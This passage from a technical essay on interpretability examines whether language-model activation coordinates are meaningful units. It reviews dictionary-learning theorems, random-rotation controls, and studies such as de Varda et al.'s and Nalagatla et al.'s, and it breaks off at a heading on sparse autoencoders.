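Unlike ICA, theorems on *dictionary learning* require sparsity, and some of them come with efficient algorithms. In these theorems, the activations are *Y* = *AX*, where each column of *Y* is one activation vector, each column of *A* is a feature direction, and each column of *X* contains the feature strengths on one input.

Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, assume that *A* is square and invertible, so there are as many features as coordinates. They also assume that each entry of *X* is independently nonzero with probability *θ* and that the nonzero values are Gaussian. If *θ* is below 1/3 and there are enough samples, an efficient algorithm finds *A* and *X* with high probability, up to order, sign and scale. In a stream with 768 coordinates, this would allow about 250 features to be active at once. An earlier efficient method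 fails when the number of active features is much above the order of √768, or about 28.

Their algorithm searches for a direction along which the activations are as sparse as possible, using a smoothed version of the L1 norm. They prove that with enough samples this objective has no misleading local minima. At *θ* = 1, all features are dense Gaussians and recovery is impossible. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) covers a broader class of strengths, including the values 1 and −1 in the example above.

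Real data need not match these models, but Sun and colleagues found encouraging results on photographs. They cut each image into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and searched for 64 perpendicular axes that made the patches sparse. For each image, searches from 100 random starting points ended with L1 norms within 0.1% of one another. This suggests that the searches found nearly equally good solutions, though not necessarily the same axes.

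Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, use fourth powers instead. Among points at distance 1 from the origin, those on an axis have the largest sum of fourth powers of their coordinates. The sum is 1 for (1, 0) and about 0.5 for (0.71, 0.71). They prove that the rotation with the highest total is close to the true one for any *θ* between 0 and 1, given enough samples, perpendicular feature directions and the same random model of *X*. This is consistent with the limit of 1/3 in the table because a feature with Gaussian strengths has a kurtosis of 3/*θ*, which stays above 3 unless the feature is always present.

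Their algorithm finds all the axes together by repeating four steps.

1. Rotate the activations by the current guess.
2. Cube every entry, so that large values dominate.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of the original activations, which sums over all samples and gives a square matrix.
4. Use the rotation nearest to this matrix as the next guess.

Varimax, a rotation that psychologists have used since the 1950s, maximises nearly the same quantity. Rohe and Zeng prove that it recovers independent factors up to order and sign if each has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis above 3, assuming the distribution is known exactly. Under further conditions, they also prove that it works on finite samples as the sample size grows. In practice, the number of factors often grows with the data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022)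 shows that whether Varimax succeeds then depends on the number of samples, the number of factors and the kurtosis.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed checking for sparse factors by plotting two coordinates against each other. If the factors are sparse, most points lie near the origin or along a few "radial streaks". When Rohe and Zeng analysed which words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, plots of the principal components showed streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and varimax rotation aligned them.

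### Some rotation, but which one?

These results identify the feature directions relative to the native axes, but none of them implies that the directions lie along those axes. If we took a model with features on its axes and rotated its weights as in the symmetry argument, the features would be exactly as sparse and independent as before. The algorithms would work just as well and would return the rotated directions. For the French and code features at 45 degrees, they would return (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

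So we need to test the native axes separately. We can run ICA or varimax from a random start and check the largest squared weight in each direction it returns. This value is 1 for a direction along a native axis, 0.5 for one halfway between two native axes, and typically about 0.015 for a random direction among 768 coordinates.

Comparing the native axes with random rotations is a weaker test, because axes can be better than random and still far from the best ones. In independently trained Pythia models, de Varda and colleagues found that the native axes had almost no advantage before training, and that the advantage grew mostly after about 30,000 steps. The axes therefore gain their advantage through training, but this doesn't show that each one comes to represent a single feature.

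### More features than coordinates

If a model has more features than coordinates, the features can't each have their own axis, but sparsity may still determine their directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) considers *m* features in *n* dimensions, with at most *k* active at once. Its main assumption is the *spark condition*, which requires that two different combinations of at most *k* features never produce the same activation vector. Given enough suitable samples, the data then have only one description with *m* directions and at most *k* active features at once, up to order and scale.

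The earlier example with French, code and legal features at 120-degree angles meets this condition if only one feature is active at a time, but not if two are. French and code together give (0.5, 0.87), which is also what the legal feature would give at a strength of −1.

Random directions meet the condition almost surely if *n* is at least a constant times *k* log(*m*/*k*), so a stream can hold far more features than it has coordinates. The data requirement is harder to meet. One version of the theorem needs *k* + 1 samples from every possible set of *k* features, which comes to 135 samples for 10 features with 2 active and about 10⁶³ for 10,000 features with 20 active. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary, so a practical method could succeed with much less data, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

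*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders. The result doesn't require a probability distribution for the feature strengths or a known number of features, but it still assumes a limit on how many features each input can contain.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem also applies when there are as many features as coordinates. If *k* is smaller than *n* and every combination of *k* features can occur, the theorem implies that only reordering and rescaling the axes keeps all the codes *k*-sparse.

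### Sparse readouts

Sparsity in how later computations use the features can also determine the axes. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies many prediction tasks that share one list of features *f*, with each task depending on only a few of them. Readouts with no sparsity constraint can't determine the axes. If the model stores *Lf* instead of *f*, where *L* is any invertible matrix, a task with weights *W* can make the same predictions by using *WL*⁻¹.

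This changes when there is a limit on how many coordinates each readout can use. A task that depends only on French needs one coordinate if French lies on an axis, and two if it lies at 45 degrees. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions on infinitely many tasks, with each readout using no more coordinates than the task has relevant features. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that each coordinate is then one feature, up to order and scale. Apart from some technical conditions, they assume that

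- the features vary enough to span the whole space;
- tasks that depend on the same features weight them in many different ways;
- for every feature, the tasks that don't use it collectively use all the others.

Without the assumption that weights vary, the sparsest axes could be the wrong ones. If the only tasks were "French plus code" and "French minus code", each task would need one coordinate on the diagonal axes but two on the true axes.

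Unlike ICA, this theorem allows correlated features. In experiments with images of simple objects whose properties were known, strong correlations made ICA much worse at finding the true features but hardly affected sparse readouts.

The theorem also applies to coordinates as the model stores them, because the limit is defined on those coordinates. In a transformer, the later layers and the unembedding would correspond to the tasks. But ordinary training doesn't impose this limit, so researchers have to measure whether the weights are concentrated on a few coordinates.

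### Reading one coordinate

A feature that lies exactly on a native axis may still be hard to read from that coordinate if other features don't lie on axes. Suppose a stream has 512 coordinates and 20 active features of size 1. One feature lies on the first axis, and the other 19 have random directions. Each of the 19 adds a random amount to coordinate 1, with a typical size of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, and together they produce noise with a standard deviation of √(19/512) ≈ 0.19.

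We decide that the aligned feature is present when coordinate 1 is above 0.6. If the noise is Gaussian, this detects the feature on 98% of the tokens that have it and gives a false alarm on about 0.09% of the others. For a feature that occurs on a fraction *f* of tokens, the share of positive readings that are right is

0.98 *f* / (0.98 *f* + 0.0009 (1 − *f*)).

If the feature occurs on 1% of tokens, a positive reading is right about 92% of the time. If it occurs on 0.01%, only about 10% of positive readings are right, even though the model's geometry is the same. With a threshold of 0.8, 84% of positive readings for the rare feature would be right, but we would miss 15% of its occurrences.

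Readings also become less reliable as more features are active. With 100 active features instead of 20, the noise rises to 0.44. Even for the feature that is active on 1% of tokens, only about 9% of readings above 0.6 are then correct.

When few features are active at once, there is less noise in the reading. But if the feature we want to read is itself very rare, false alarms outnumber true detections. Choosing better axes wouldn't solve this problem, because it affects features in any direction, but a nonlinear step that also uses the other coordinates might.

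Rare features are also hard to find by their kurtosis. In the example with 20 active features, the kurtosis of coordinate 1 across inputs is 7.2 if its feature occurs on 1% of tokens, but 3.07 if it occurs on 0.01%. A value close to 3 therefore doesn't rule out that a coordinate is perfectly aligned with a rare concept.

In this example, changing the coordinate is more selective than reading it. Reducing coordinate 1 from 1 to 0 removes the aligned feature entirely but changes the reading of every other feature by only about 0.04. The change therefore affects almost nothing but one concept, although other concepts can still substantially affect the coordinate's value.

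### Correlated features

Texts in French mention Paris more often than other texts do, so the features for French and Paris aren't independent. Suppose their correlation is 0.5, their variances are equal and their directions are perpendicular. ICA methods commonly begin by *whitening* the data, which means rescaling it so that its variance is 1 in every direction. This shrinks the data along the direction in which both features rise together and stretches it along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The angle between the two feature directions therefore grows from 90 to 120 degrees. A method that then considers only perpendicular axes can't match both directions, and if it splits the error evenly, each axis is off by 15 degrees.

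This happens even if the two features lie exactly on native axes. When ICA returns different axes, the native ones may still be right, and the independence assumption may have failed.

Correlated features are also a problem for learned dictionaries. Classical theorems require *low coherence*, meaning that feature directions are close enough to perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, partly because their features are correlated, and calls identifiability an unsolved problem for sparse autoencoders.

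### Hierarchies

Every text about dogs is also about animals. If "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), texts about other animals are at (1, 0) and texts about dogs are at (1, 1). No text is at (0, 1), so the data lack one of the combinations that Hillar and Sommer's sampling schemes require.

Optimizing for sparse codes can then produce the wrong axes. On the true axes, "animal" and "dog", the L1 norm is 2 for texts about dogs and 1 for texts about other animals. On axes turned by 45 degrees it is 1.41 for both, so the turned axes have the lower average if more than 41% of the animal texts are about dogs. A learned dictionary with non-perpendicular directions can be even sparser, with one entry for "dog" and one for "animal other than a dog". Each animal text then activates only one entry, but no entry stands for animals in general.

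Sparse readouts can avoid this problem even if "dog" never occurs without "animal", because the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues requires some tasks that depend on one and not the other. That assumption would fail too if every later computation that used "dog" also used "animal".

### Dense features

Some features of a text, such as how formal it is, are dense, meaning that they are present to some degree in every input. If two dense features are roughly Gaussian, no method based on independence or kurtosis can separate them. If they take only two values, as in the last row of the table, a search for high kurtosis or a low L1 norm finds the diagonal axes instead of the true ones. A test of independence would still find the true axes, so it is safer than a search for sparse coordinates when some features may be dense.

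### Features that need several dimensions

All the results so far assume that each feature is one number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found representations that don't fit this assumption. Using sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, they grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Other groups contained circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

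Two coordinates can describe such a circle, but neither stands for a day. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). If the days are also equally common, the kurtosis of a coordinate in this plane is 1.5 at every angle, so fourth-power methods cannot single out any axes. The L1 norm varies with the angle by less than 1%.

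A two-dimensional pattern could still be a combination of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like dog breeds that each have their own axis. They measure reducibility with two indices.

- The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations. It is zero if the parts are independent at some angle.
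- The *mixture index* is the largest share of active inputs on which some projection, after a shift, is close to zero. If each weekday had its own axis, that axis would be zero on six days out of seven. On the circle, a narrow band can cover at most two days.

The weekday circle had a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical groups of dictionary entries, as expected of an irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for calculations with days and months.

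They believed that positions between two days represent time continuously, because adding "early" or "late" to a day shifted its representation toward the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day's representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's representation partway toward the next day's barely changed the hour the model predicted.

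When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The regions where behaviour changed slowly extended inward and outward from each day like spokes. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

On that view, we could describe the weekdays as seven features that share a plane and never occur together, instead of one two-dimensional feature. The spokes make this description attractive because each day has its own direction. But seven directions in a plane can't all lie on its two axes, so single coordinates are the wrong units under either description.

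### A checklist

A researcher who wants to treat native coordinates as units can test the assumptions separately. A failed test has different consequences for different arguments. For example, correlated features undermine ICA but not the argument from sparse readouts, which also doesn't need sparse features.

| Assumption | Observable test |
|---|---|
| The features are sparse and not Gaussian | Measure each coordinate's kurtosis across inputs and compare it with random rotations of the same activations. Plot pairs of coordinates and look for streaks along the axes. |
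| The features are independent | Check whether two coordinates are large together more often, or less often, than their separate frequencies predict. |
| There are no more features than coordinates | On new activations, check whether a dictionary with more entries than coordinates gives a smaller error at the same number of active entries. |
| Features occur in all combinations | With labelled texts, look for concepts that never occur without another concept. |
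| Each feature needs only one dimension | Compute the separability and mixture indices for groups of related directions, and look for circles or other shapes. |
| The data determine one set of axes | Run ICA or varimax from many random starts and on separate samples, and compare the axes it finds. |
| The native axes are that set | Check whether each direction found has one squared weight close to 1. |
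| Later layers read each feature from few coordinates | Compare how concentrated the reading weights are before and after a random rotation. |
| One coordinate is enough to detect the feature | Measure how often a high value is right on ordinary text, where the concept is as rare as it normally is. |

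## Do ordinary coordinates carry more meaning than random directions?

Several tests in the checklist compare a model's original coordinates with random rotations of the same activations. Any claim that the coordinates are meaningful needs this comparison, because many patterns that seem specific to a coordinate also appear along almost any other direction. If an analysis gives nearly the same result after several random rotations, the result reflects the geometry of the activations rather than anything specific to the coordinates. If the result is clearly worse after rotation, the original coordinates are better than random directions for that purpose.

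### One coordinate, three interpretations

A common way to interpret a unit is to collect the inputs on which its value is highest and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by the final layer's 768 coordinates at the marker BERT puts at the start of every input.

The top Quora questions for coordinate 221 asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing interpretation of the coordinate.

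To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest values of a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 6.80 |
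| highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.89 |
| at random | 29 | 14% | 5.05 |

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for coordinates. Comparing the coordinates only with random sentences would have suggested that most coordinates encode a concept. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

Random directions produce patterns because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same region of activation space, so they share a topic or a form. In the same way, the ten northernmost addresses in a country are probably in one village, but latitude doesn't represent that village. The datasets also occupy different regions, and a linear classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from, so the sentences at the extremes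 differ from one dataset to the next.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction everywhere in the space, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only within one kind of text. As a rough test, they tracked how often words occurred as a coordinate increased. Within a single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs had a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

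These results undermine interpretations based on top examples, but they don't show that BERT's coordinates are arbitrary. The annotators looked at 25 coordinates and judged ten sentences at a time, so they could not have detected a small advantage over random directions.

### A score that depends on the axes

De Varda and colleagues measured this advantage with the matching procedure described earlier. The target can be another model, brain recordings or a linguistic property. The score is the average correlation of the matched pairs on new inputs, with the sign reversed for pairs that correlated negatively during matching.

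They computed this score for the native axes, for ten random rotations, and for an "optimal" rotation found by gradient descent starting from the native axes. In the French and code example, suppose the target is French itself and the two features are independent and equally variable. The native score is 1 if French lies on a native axis, and 0.71, the lowest possible, if French lies at 45 degrees to the axes. The optimal score is 1 in both cases. A random rotation scores 0.90 on average, because the better of its two axes is never more than 45 degrees from French.

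Random axes match a given direction much less closely when there are many dimensions. If the activations in a 768-dimensional stream varied equally in all directions, the best of 768 random axes would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with any given direction. If each native axis lined up with a concept, native axes could therefore match concepts much better than random ones.

### The native axes are slightly better

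De Varda and colleagues studied 12 language models from six families (GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba), ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The three Mamba models are not transformers but have a similar running vector. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over its tokens.

The researchers first compared Pythia-160M with the other models on 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. When they rotated the axes gradually, multiplying all the angles of a rotation by a fraction between 0 and 1, the score declined in every pair.

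One comparison used a second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed. The native score was 0.30, higher than in the other pairs, but rotation reduced it by about the same amount. Sharing an architecture therefore improved the overall match but did not noticeably increase the advantage of the native axes.

The next target was human brain activity, recorded with functional MRI while people read the same 627 sentences in two experiments. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. De Varda and colleagues used voxels in the language network, a group of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Random rotation reduced the average score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for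 the most reliable voxels, which they used, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had average correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13.

The last five targets were linguistic properties. For three of them, a coordinate had to distinguish acceptable items from unacceptable ones, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" from "caterpillars, and other gems". For the other two, it had to track people's ratings of words.

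| Property | Material | Native minus random | Models with a positive difference | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word endings | 998 pairs of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| grammar | 12,000 sentence pairs | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| category membership | 551 sentence pairs | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| sensory ratings | 13,372 words, 6 ratings each | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
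| emotional ratings | 13,372 words, 3 ratings each | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The optimal axes were far better than the native ones for other models and for linguistic properties, but the difference was smaller for the brain data. In an analysis of all voxels in the language network, the native axes were about a third of the way from random to optimal.

To get the optimal score for one linguistic property, the rotation only has to point a single axis in the best direction, much as a linear probe would. De Varda and colleagues also fitted one shared rotation to all 16 linguistic tasks and got nearly the same scores, so the tasks do not need separate rotations. But the tasks involve only 23 labels or ratings, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates, more than enough to give each label or rating its own axis. This result therefore doesn't show that any one set of axes would suit all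 the concepts in a model.

### How much does a small gap mean?

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. De Varda and colleagues checked eight targets at four model depths, and the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28. For grammar, it was positive for all 12 types of rule. If the native axes had no advantage and the models were independent, all 12 models would favour those axes only once in 4,096 tries. The models aren't fully independent, since several belong to the same family and all the comparisons between models involve the same Pythia model. But this can't easily explain why the effect also appears in brain recordings and word ratings.

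The gap between models is small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variance, and 0.25 to about 6%, so most of the match remains after rotation. The random score is also about twice the 0.12 calculated above. A likely reason is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and almost every axis captures some of this shared variation.

An average gap also doesn't show how many coordinates are special. Many target units can match the same coordinate, and for a property such as grammaticality only the best coordinate in each layer counts. The rest could be as arbitrary as random directions. But the method may also miss some meaningful coordinates, because averaging over all the tokens in a sentence dilutes any coordinate that responds to just one word.

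Outlier coordinates could produce a gap between coordinates and random directions even if all the other coordinates were arbitrary. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes a standard deviation of about 30/√768 ≈ 1.1 to each axis, roughly doubling the axis's variance. This makes the rotated axes a worse match for everything except the outlier. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, because their huge activations had inflated the results. They also standardised each column of the activations, which removes differences in scale if it is done before the rotation.

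They describe the native axes as "partially canonical" and say explicitly that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic. They note that earlier work by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues found native axes much closer to the optimum in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain. They suggest that language may require the same units to take part in more computations at once, but they haven't tested this.

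### Readouts from fewer coordinates

De Varda and colleagues also measured readout sparsity. For each linguistic task, they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, fitted a weighted sum of all the coordinates to predict the label or rating, and computed the kurtosis of the weights. If ten of 768 otherwise Gaussian weights are five times the typical size, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 6.4.

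In all 12 models, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than on randomly rotated axes, for both the labels and the ratings. Information about these properties is therefore more concentrated on particular coordinates than it would be in a random basis.

This is weaker than the condition in the theorem about sparse readouts, which requires each task to read only as many coordinates as it has relevant features. A readout can have a few large weights and still need hundreds of small ones. The researchers also fitted these readouts themselves, and the model's later layers may use different weights. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating a computation on a few units could reduce interference between computations, but say they did not test this directly.

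### The advantage grows during training

De Varda and colleagues tracked this advantage across 29 checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they compared two models of the same size that differed in random seed and data order. The advantage develops mostly after about 30,000 steps.

Before training, the average gap between native and random axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. After 143,000 steps, the gap had grown in all five model sizes, averaging 0.014 and ranging from 0.009 to 0.017.

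In all sizes except the smallest, the native, random and optimal scores for the match between models peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. The gap kept growing slowly through these changes. In the two largest models, a similarity measure that ignores the choice of axes increased throughout training. Models can therefore become more alike in their geometry while their individual coordinates match less well.

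De Varda and colleagues mention the Adam optimizer as one possible cause. They also suggest that a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons could respond to the same things as those neurons. They did not vary either factor in their experiments.

### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the much stronger claim that the native basis is already good enough for reading concepts from a model. On this view, each coordinate's sign encodes content, and its size encodes only strength. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) develops the method further and applies it to four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

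1. Run the model on every token in its vocabulary separately, each after a marker for the start of a text. Record only whether each coordinate is positive or negative.
2. Choose up to 50 example words for a concept, such as "animal". For each coordinate, find the share of these words with a positive sign, *p*₊, and the share among all other tokens, *p*₋.
3. Compute the coordinate's score, (1 + |*p*₊ − *p*₋|)/2. It is 0.5 if the sign is uninformative and 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly.
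4. Keep all coordinates that score at least 0.75, along with the sign that is typical of the concept. To test a new token, count how many of these coordinates have the expected sign.

Across 175 concepts, the best single coordinate for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, depending on the model. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate rarely scored above about 0.65.

Even a coordinate with a score of 0.87 can be a poor detector. For example, it could be positive for 94% of animal words and 20% of other tokens. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens that includes 500 animal words, it would then be positive for 470 animal words and about 50,000 other tokens. Less than 1% of the tokens with positive values would be animal words.

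Groups of coordinates detected concepts almost perfectly. Their mean AUC, the probability that a random word from the concept scores higher than a random other word, was at least 0.998 in every model. The mean was 0.977 when the other words came from closely related concepts (for animals, these included food and body parts).

Weak detectors can combine into an accurate one if their errors are largely independent. Suppose 40 coordinates each have the expected sign for 85% of animal words and 35% of other tokens, which gives each a score of 0.75. On average, an animal word has the expected sign in 34 of the 40 coordinates, and another token has it in 14. If the errors are independent, the standard deviations are only about 2.3 and 3.0, so the two groups hardly overlap.

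In the earlier version, Nalagatla left out the marker at the start and reported lower single-coordinate scores, between 0.77 and 0.84. When Nalagatla and colleagues removed the marker in Gemma 3-4B, the number of concepts with a coordinate scoring at least 0.75 fell from 175 to 137. They attribute this to the model never seeing text without the marker in training. Massive activations may also contribute, since a word without a marker before it is the first token.

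The signs are less stable in running text than for isolated words. About 58% of coordinates kept the sign typical of the concept, and those that changed sign mostly had small values. The groups still detected their concepts in context, with an average AUC between 0.82 and 0.96.

### Flipping one sign does nothing

Nalagatla and colleagues also tested whether the signs affect what the model predicts. In a late layer, they reversed the signs of a concept's group of coordinates without changing their sizes, then measured the model's scores for words that belong to the concept. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and concept, these scores fell by about 5 to 24 points. Reversing the same number of random coordinates changed the scores by at most 4.3 points.

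The effect appeared only when they flipped more than roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. According to Nalagatla, flipping a single coordinate has no effect because the others outweigh it. This counts against the causal claim that changing a single coordinate changes its concept and nothing else.

The groups also overlap, which makes this a distributed code in the connectionists' terms. Two concepts share about 35% of their coordinates, and flipping one concept's group can affect the other concept. When the researchers left out the shared coordinates, the flips affected the other concept no more than random flips did.

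As a further control, they forced the coordinates *toward* the expected signs, which had little effect. They take this as evidence that the sign matters and the size does not. But most of the coordinates already had the expected sign, so this edit changed the activations much less than reversing the signs did.

The coordinates that best detect a concept are also mostly not the ones that the unembedding uses to predict its words. Nalagatla and colleagues compared how well each coordinate detects a concept with the typical sign of its weight for that concept's words, and found a rank correlation of only 0.01 to 0.11. A good detector of "animal" may therefore have little direct influence on whether the model writes about animals.

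### Signs also work along random axes

None of this shows that the native axes are necessary, because signs along random axes also preserve similarity. Suppose the angle between two activations is *θ*, in radians. For a random axis, the probability that both have the same sign is

1 − *θ*/π.

Only the axis's projection onto the plane containing the two activations affects the signs of their coordinates along the axis. The signs differ when the line perpendicular to that projection in the plane separates the two activations. This happens for a fraction *θ*/π of all orientations, where *θ* is the angle between the activations.

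Two activations 60 degrees apart have the same sign on about 67% of random axes, compared with 50% for two that are 90 degrees apart. In a stream with 2,560 random axes, the share typically differs from 67% by only about 0.9 percentage points, an error of less than 2 degrees in the angle. If animal words have similar activations, their signs will therefore agree unusually often in almost any basis.

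The comparison with random sets of words shows that the high scores aren't just the result of picking the best of thousands of coordinates. It doesn't test whether ordinary coordinates carry more meaning than random directions, because random words have little in common and their signs agree less often whichever axes we use. A random rotation might preserve the high scores.

A random axis can even score 0.87. A coordinate that is positive for exactly half of the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, so a higher score requires an imbalance between positive and negative signs. Random axes also have this imbalance if the average activation is away from the origin. Suppose the average is half as far from the origin as a typical token is from the average, and two words from the concept have a cosine similarity of 0.5 after we subtract the average. Suppose also that the values along each axis are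 roughly Gaussian. About one in 2,400 random axes would then score 0.87 or higher, so a random basis with 2,560 axes would typically contain one. This result depends on the assumed values, but they don't require any special axes.

Nalagatla and colleagues also replaced every value in the final activations with 1 or −1 before applying the unembedding. This preserved 56% to 94% of the top-5 accuracy, depending on the model, whereas shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced it to zero. Random axes could work just as well here too. The cosine similarity between a vector and its signs is the vector's average absolute value divided by its root mean square. This is 0.80 for Gaussian values and 0.63 in the earlier example with 1,279 ordinary coordinates and one value of 30. A random rotation raises the similarity in that example to about 0.80, so keeping only the signs could distort the activations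 less after a rotation.

Nalagatla and colleagues also compare logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the coordinates, with a small neural network that can combine them in more complex ways. The network did no better, which shows that a linear readout is sufficient. They conclude that reading coordinates individually loses nothing, but a weighted sum can represent any direction, whether or not it lies on an axis, so a linear readout would be equally sufficient after a rotation.

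### The missing control

Besides the random word sets and the flipped signs, the appendices contain several other controls, including one that uses untrained versions of three models. In these, the best coordinates scored only 0.60 to 0.68 on average, and at most 11 of the 175 concepts had a coordinate that reached 0.75. Training is therefore necessary for high scores, but it also gives related words similar activations, which would raise scores along random axes as well. Nalagatla and colleagues report no control in which they randomly rotate the activations of a trained model and repeat the analysis.

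The closest substitute is an experiment by Nalagatla and colleagues on the basic toy network of Elhage and colleagues, whose architecture gives the hidden layer no privileged basis. Sign patterns detected 88% to 100% of the features the network represented, the same number as projecting onto each feature's own direction. With 41 features in 20 dimensions, both methods detected all 41. Signs can therefore reveal features even when nothing in the architecture ties those features to the axes. This is compatible with how Nalagatla and colleagues present the experiment, as evidence that signs are sufficient for reading features.

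A good rotation control would have to account for outliers. A coordinate with huge values determines only its own sign before a rotation, but afterward it contributes to every axis and can determine many of the signs. This could lower the scores even if the ordinary coordinates were arbitrary. To avoid this, researchers could rotate only the other coordinates, then compare the best single-coordinate scores and the AUC of the groups before and after.

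## Would other axes or a learned dictionary give better units?

Native coordinates are at best slightly better than random directions, which are a weak baseline. De Varda and colleagues also found that the best direction for a single property, such as grammaticality, matches it far better than any coordinate does. Finding such directions is harder when nobody knows the properties in advance. A better set of axes, with no more axes than before, would be enough if the features are merely misaligned with the native coordinates, but not if they are in superposition. So far, learned dictionaries have given much clearer units than any set of axes, but different training runs give partly different dictionaries.

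### The same number of axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) choose axes from the activations without considering how later layers use them. Activations can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting anything the model computes.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) designed axes that do take later layers into account. They wanted to test whether features are misaligned rather than in superposition, so they allowed no more axes than the layer has dimensions. Their method applies only PCA to the last layer, then works backwards, taking these steps in each earlier layer:

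1. Apply PCA, drop the directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. For many inputs, calculate how much a small change along each remaining direction would change each axis of the next layer.
3. Use a singular value decomposition of these effects to choose new axes. Drop the axes with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The results on toy models were encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. Across the middle layers of all five networks, about 14 PCA axes appeared irrelevant to the output, compared with three of the new axes. But the new axes were no purer overall, since in four of the five networks PCA found at least as many axes dominated by a single frequency as the new method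 did.

They also trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. The new method put the distinction between animals and vehicles on one axis per layer, while PCA spread it over several. When they replaced each image's value on this axis with the average for its true category, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good causal evidence that the axis carries this distinction.

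The method helped much less with language models. In GPT-2 small, the four leading axes tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found much the same. Most other axes had no clear interpretation. Axis 109, for example, was highest mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and lowest on "cos" and similar tokens, but neither pattern explained the values in between. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model, the new axes interacted more sparsely than PCA's but were no easier to interpret.

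This failure could be due to superposition, in which case no set of 768 axes could separate the features. But the failure doesn't establish superposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not proved that their procedure finds the axes with the sparsest interactions. They also said that sparse autoencoder features seemed easier to interpret than their own.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

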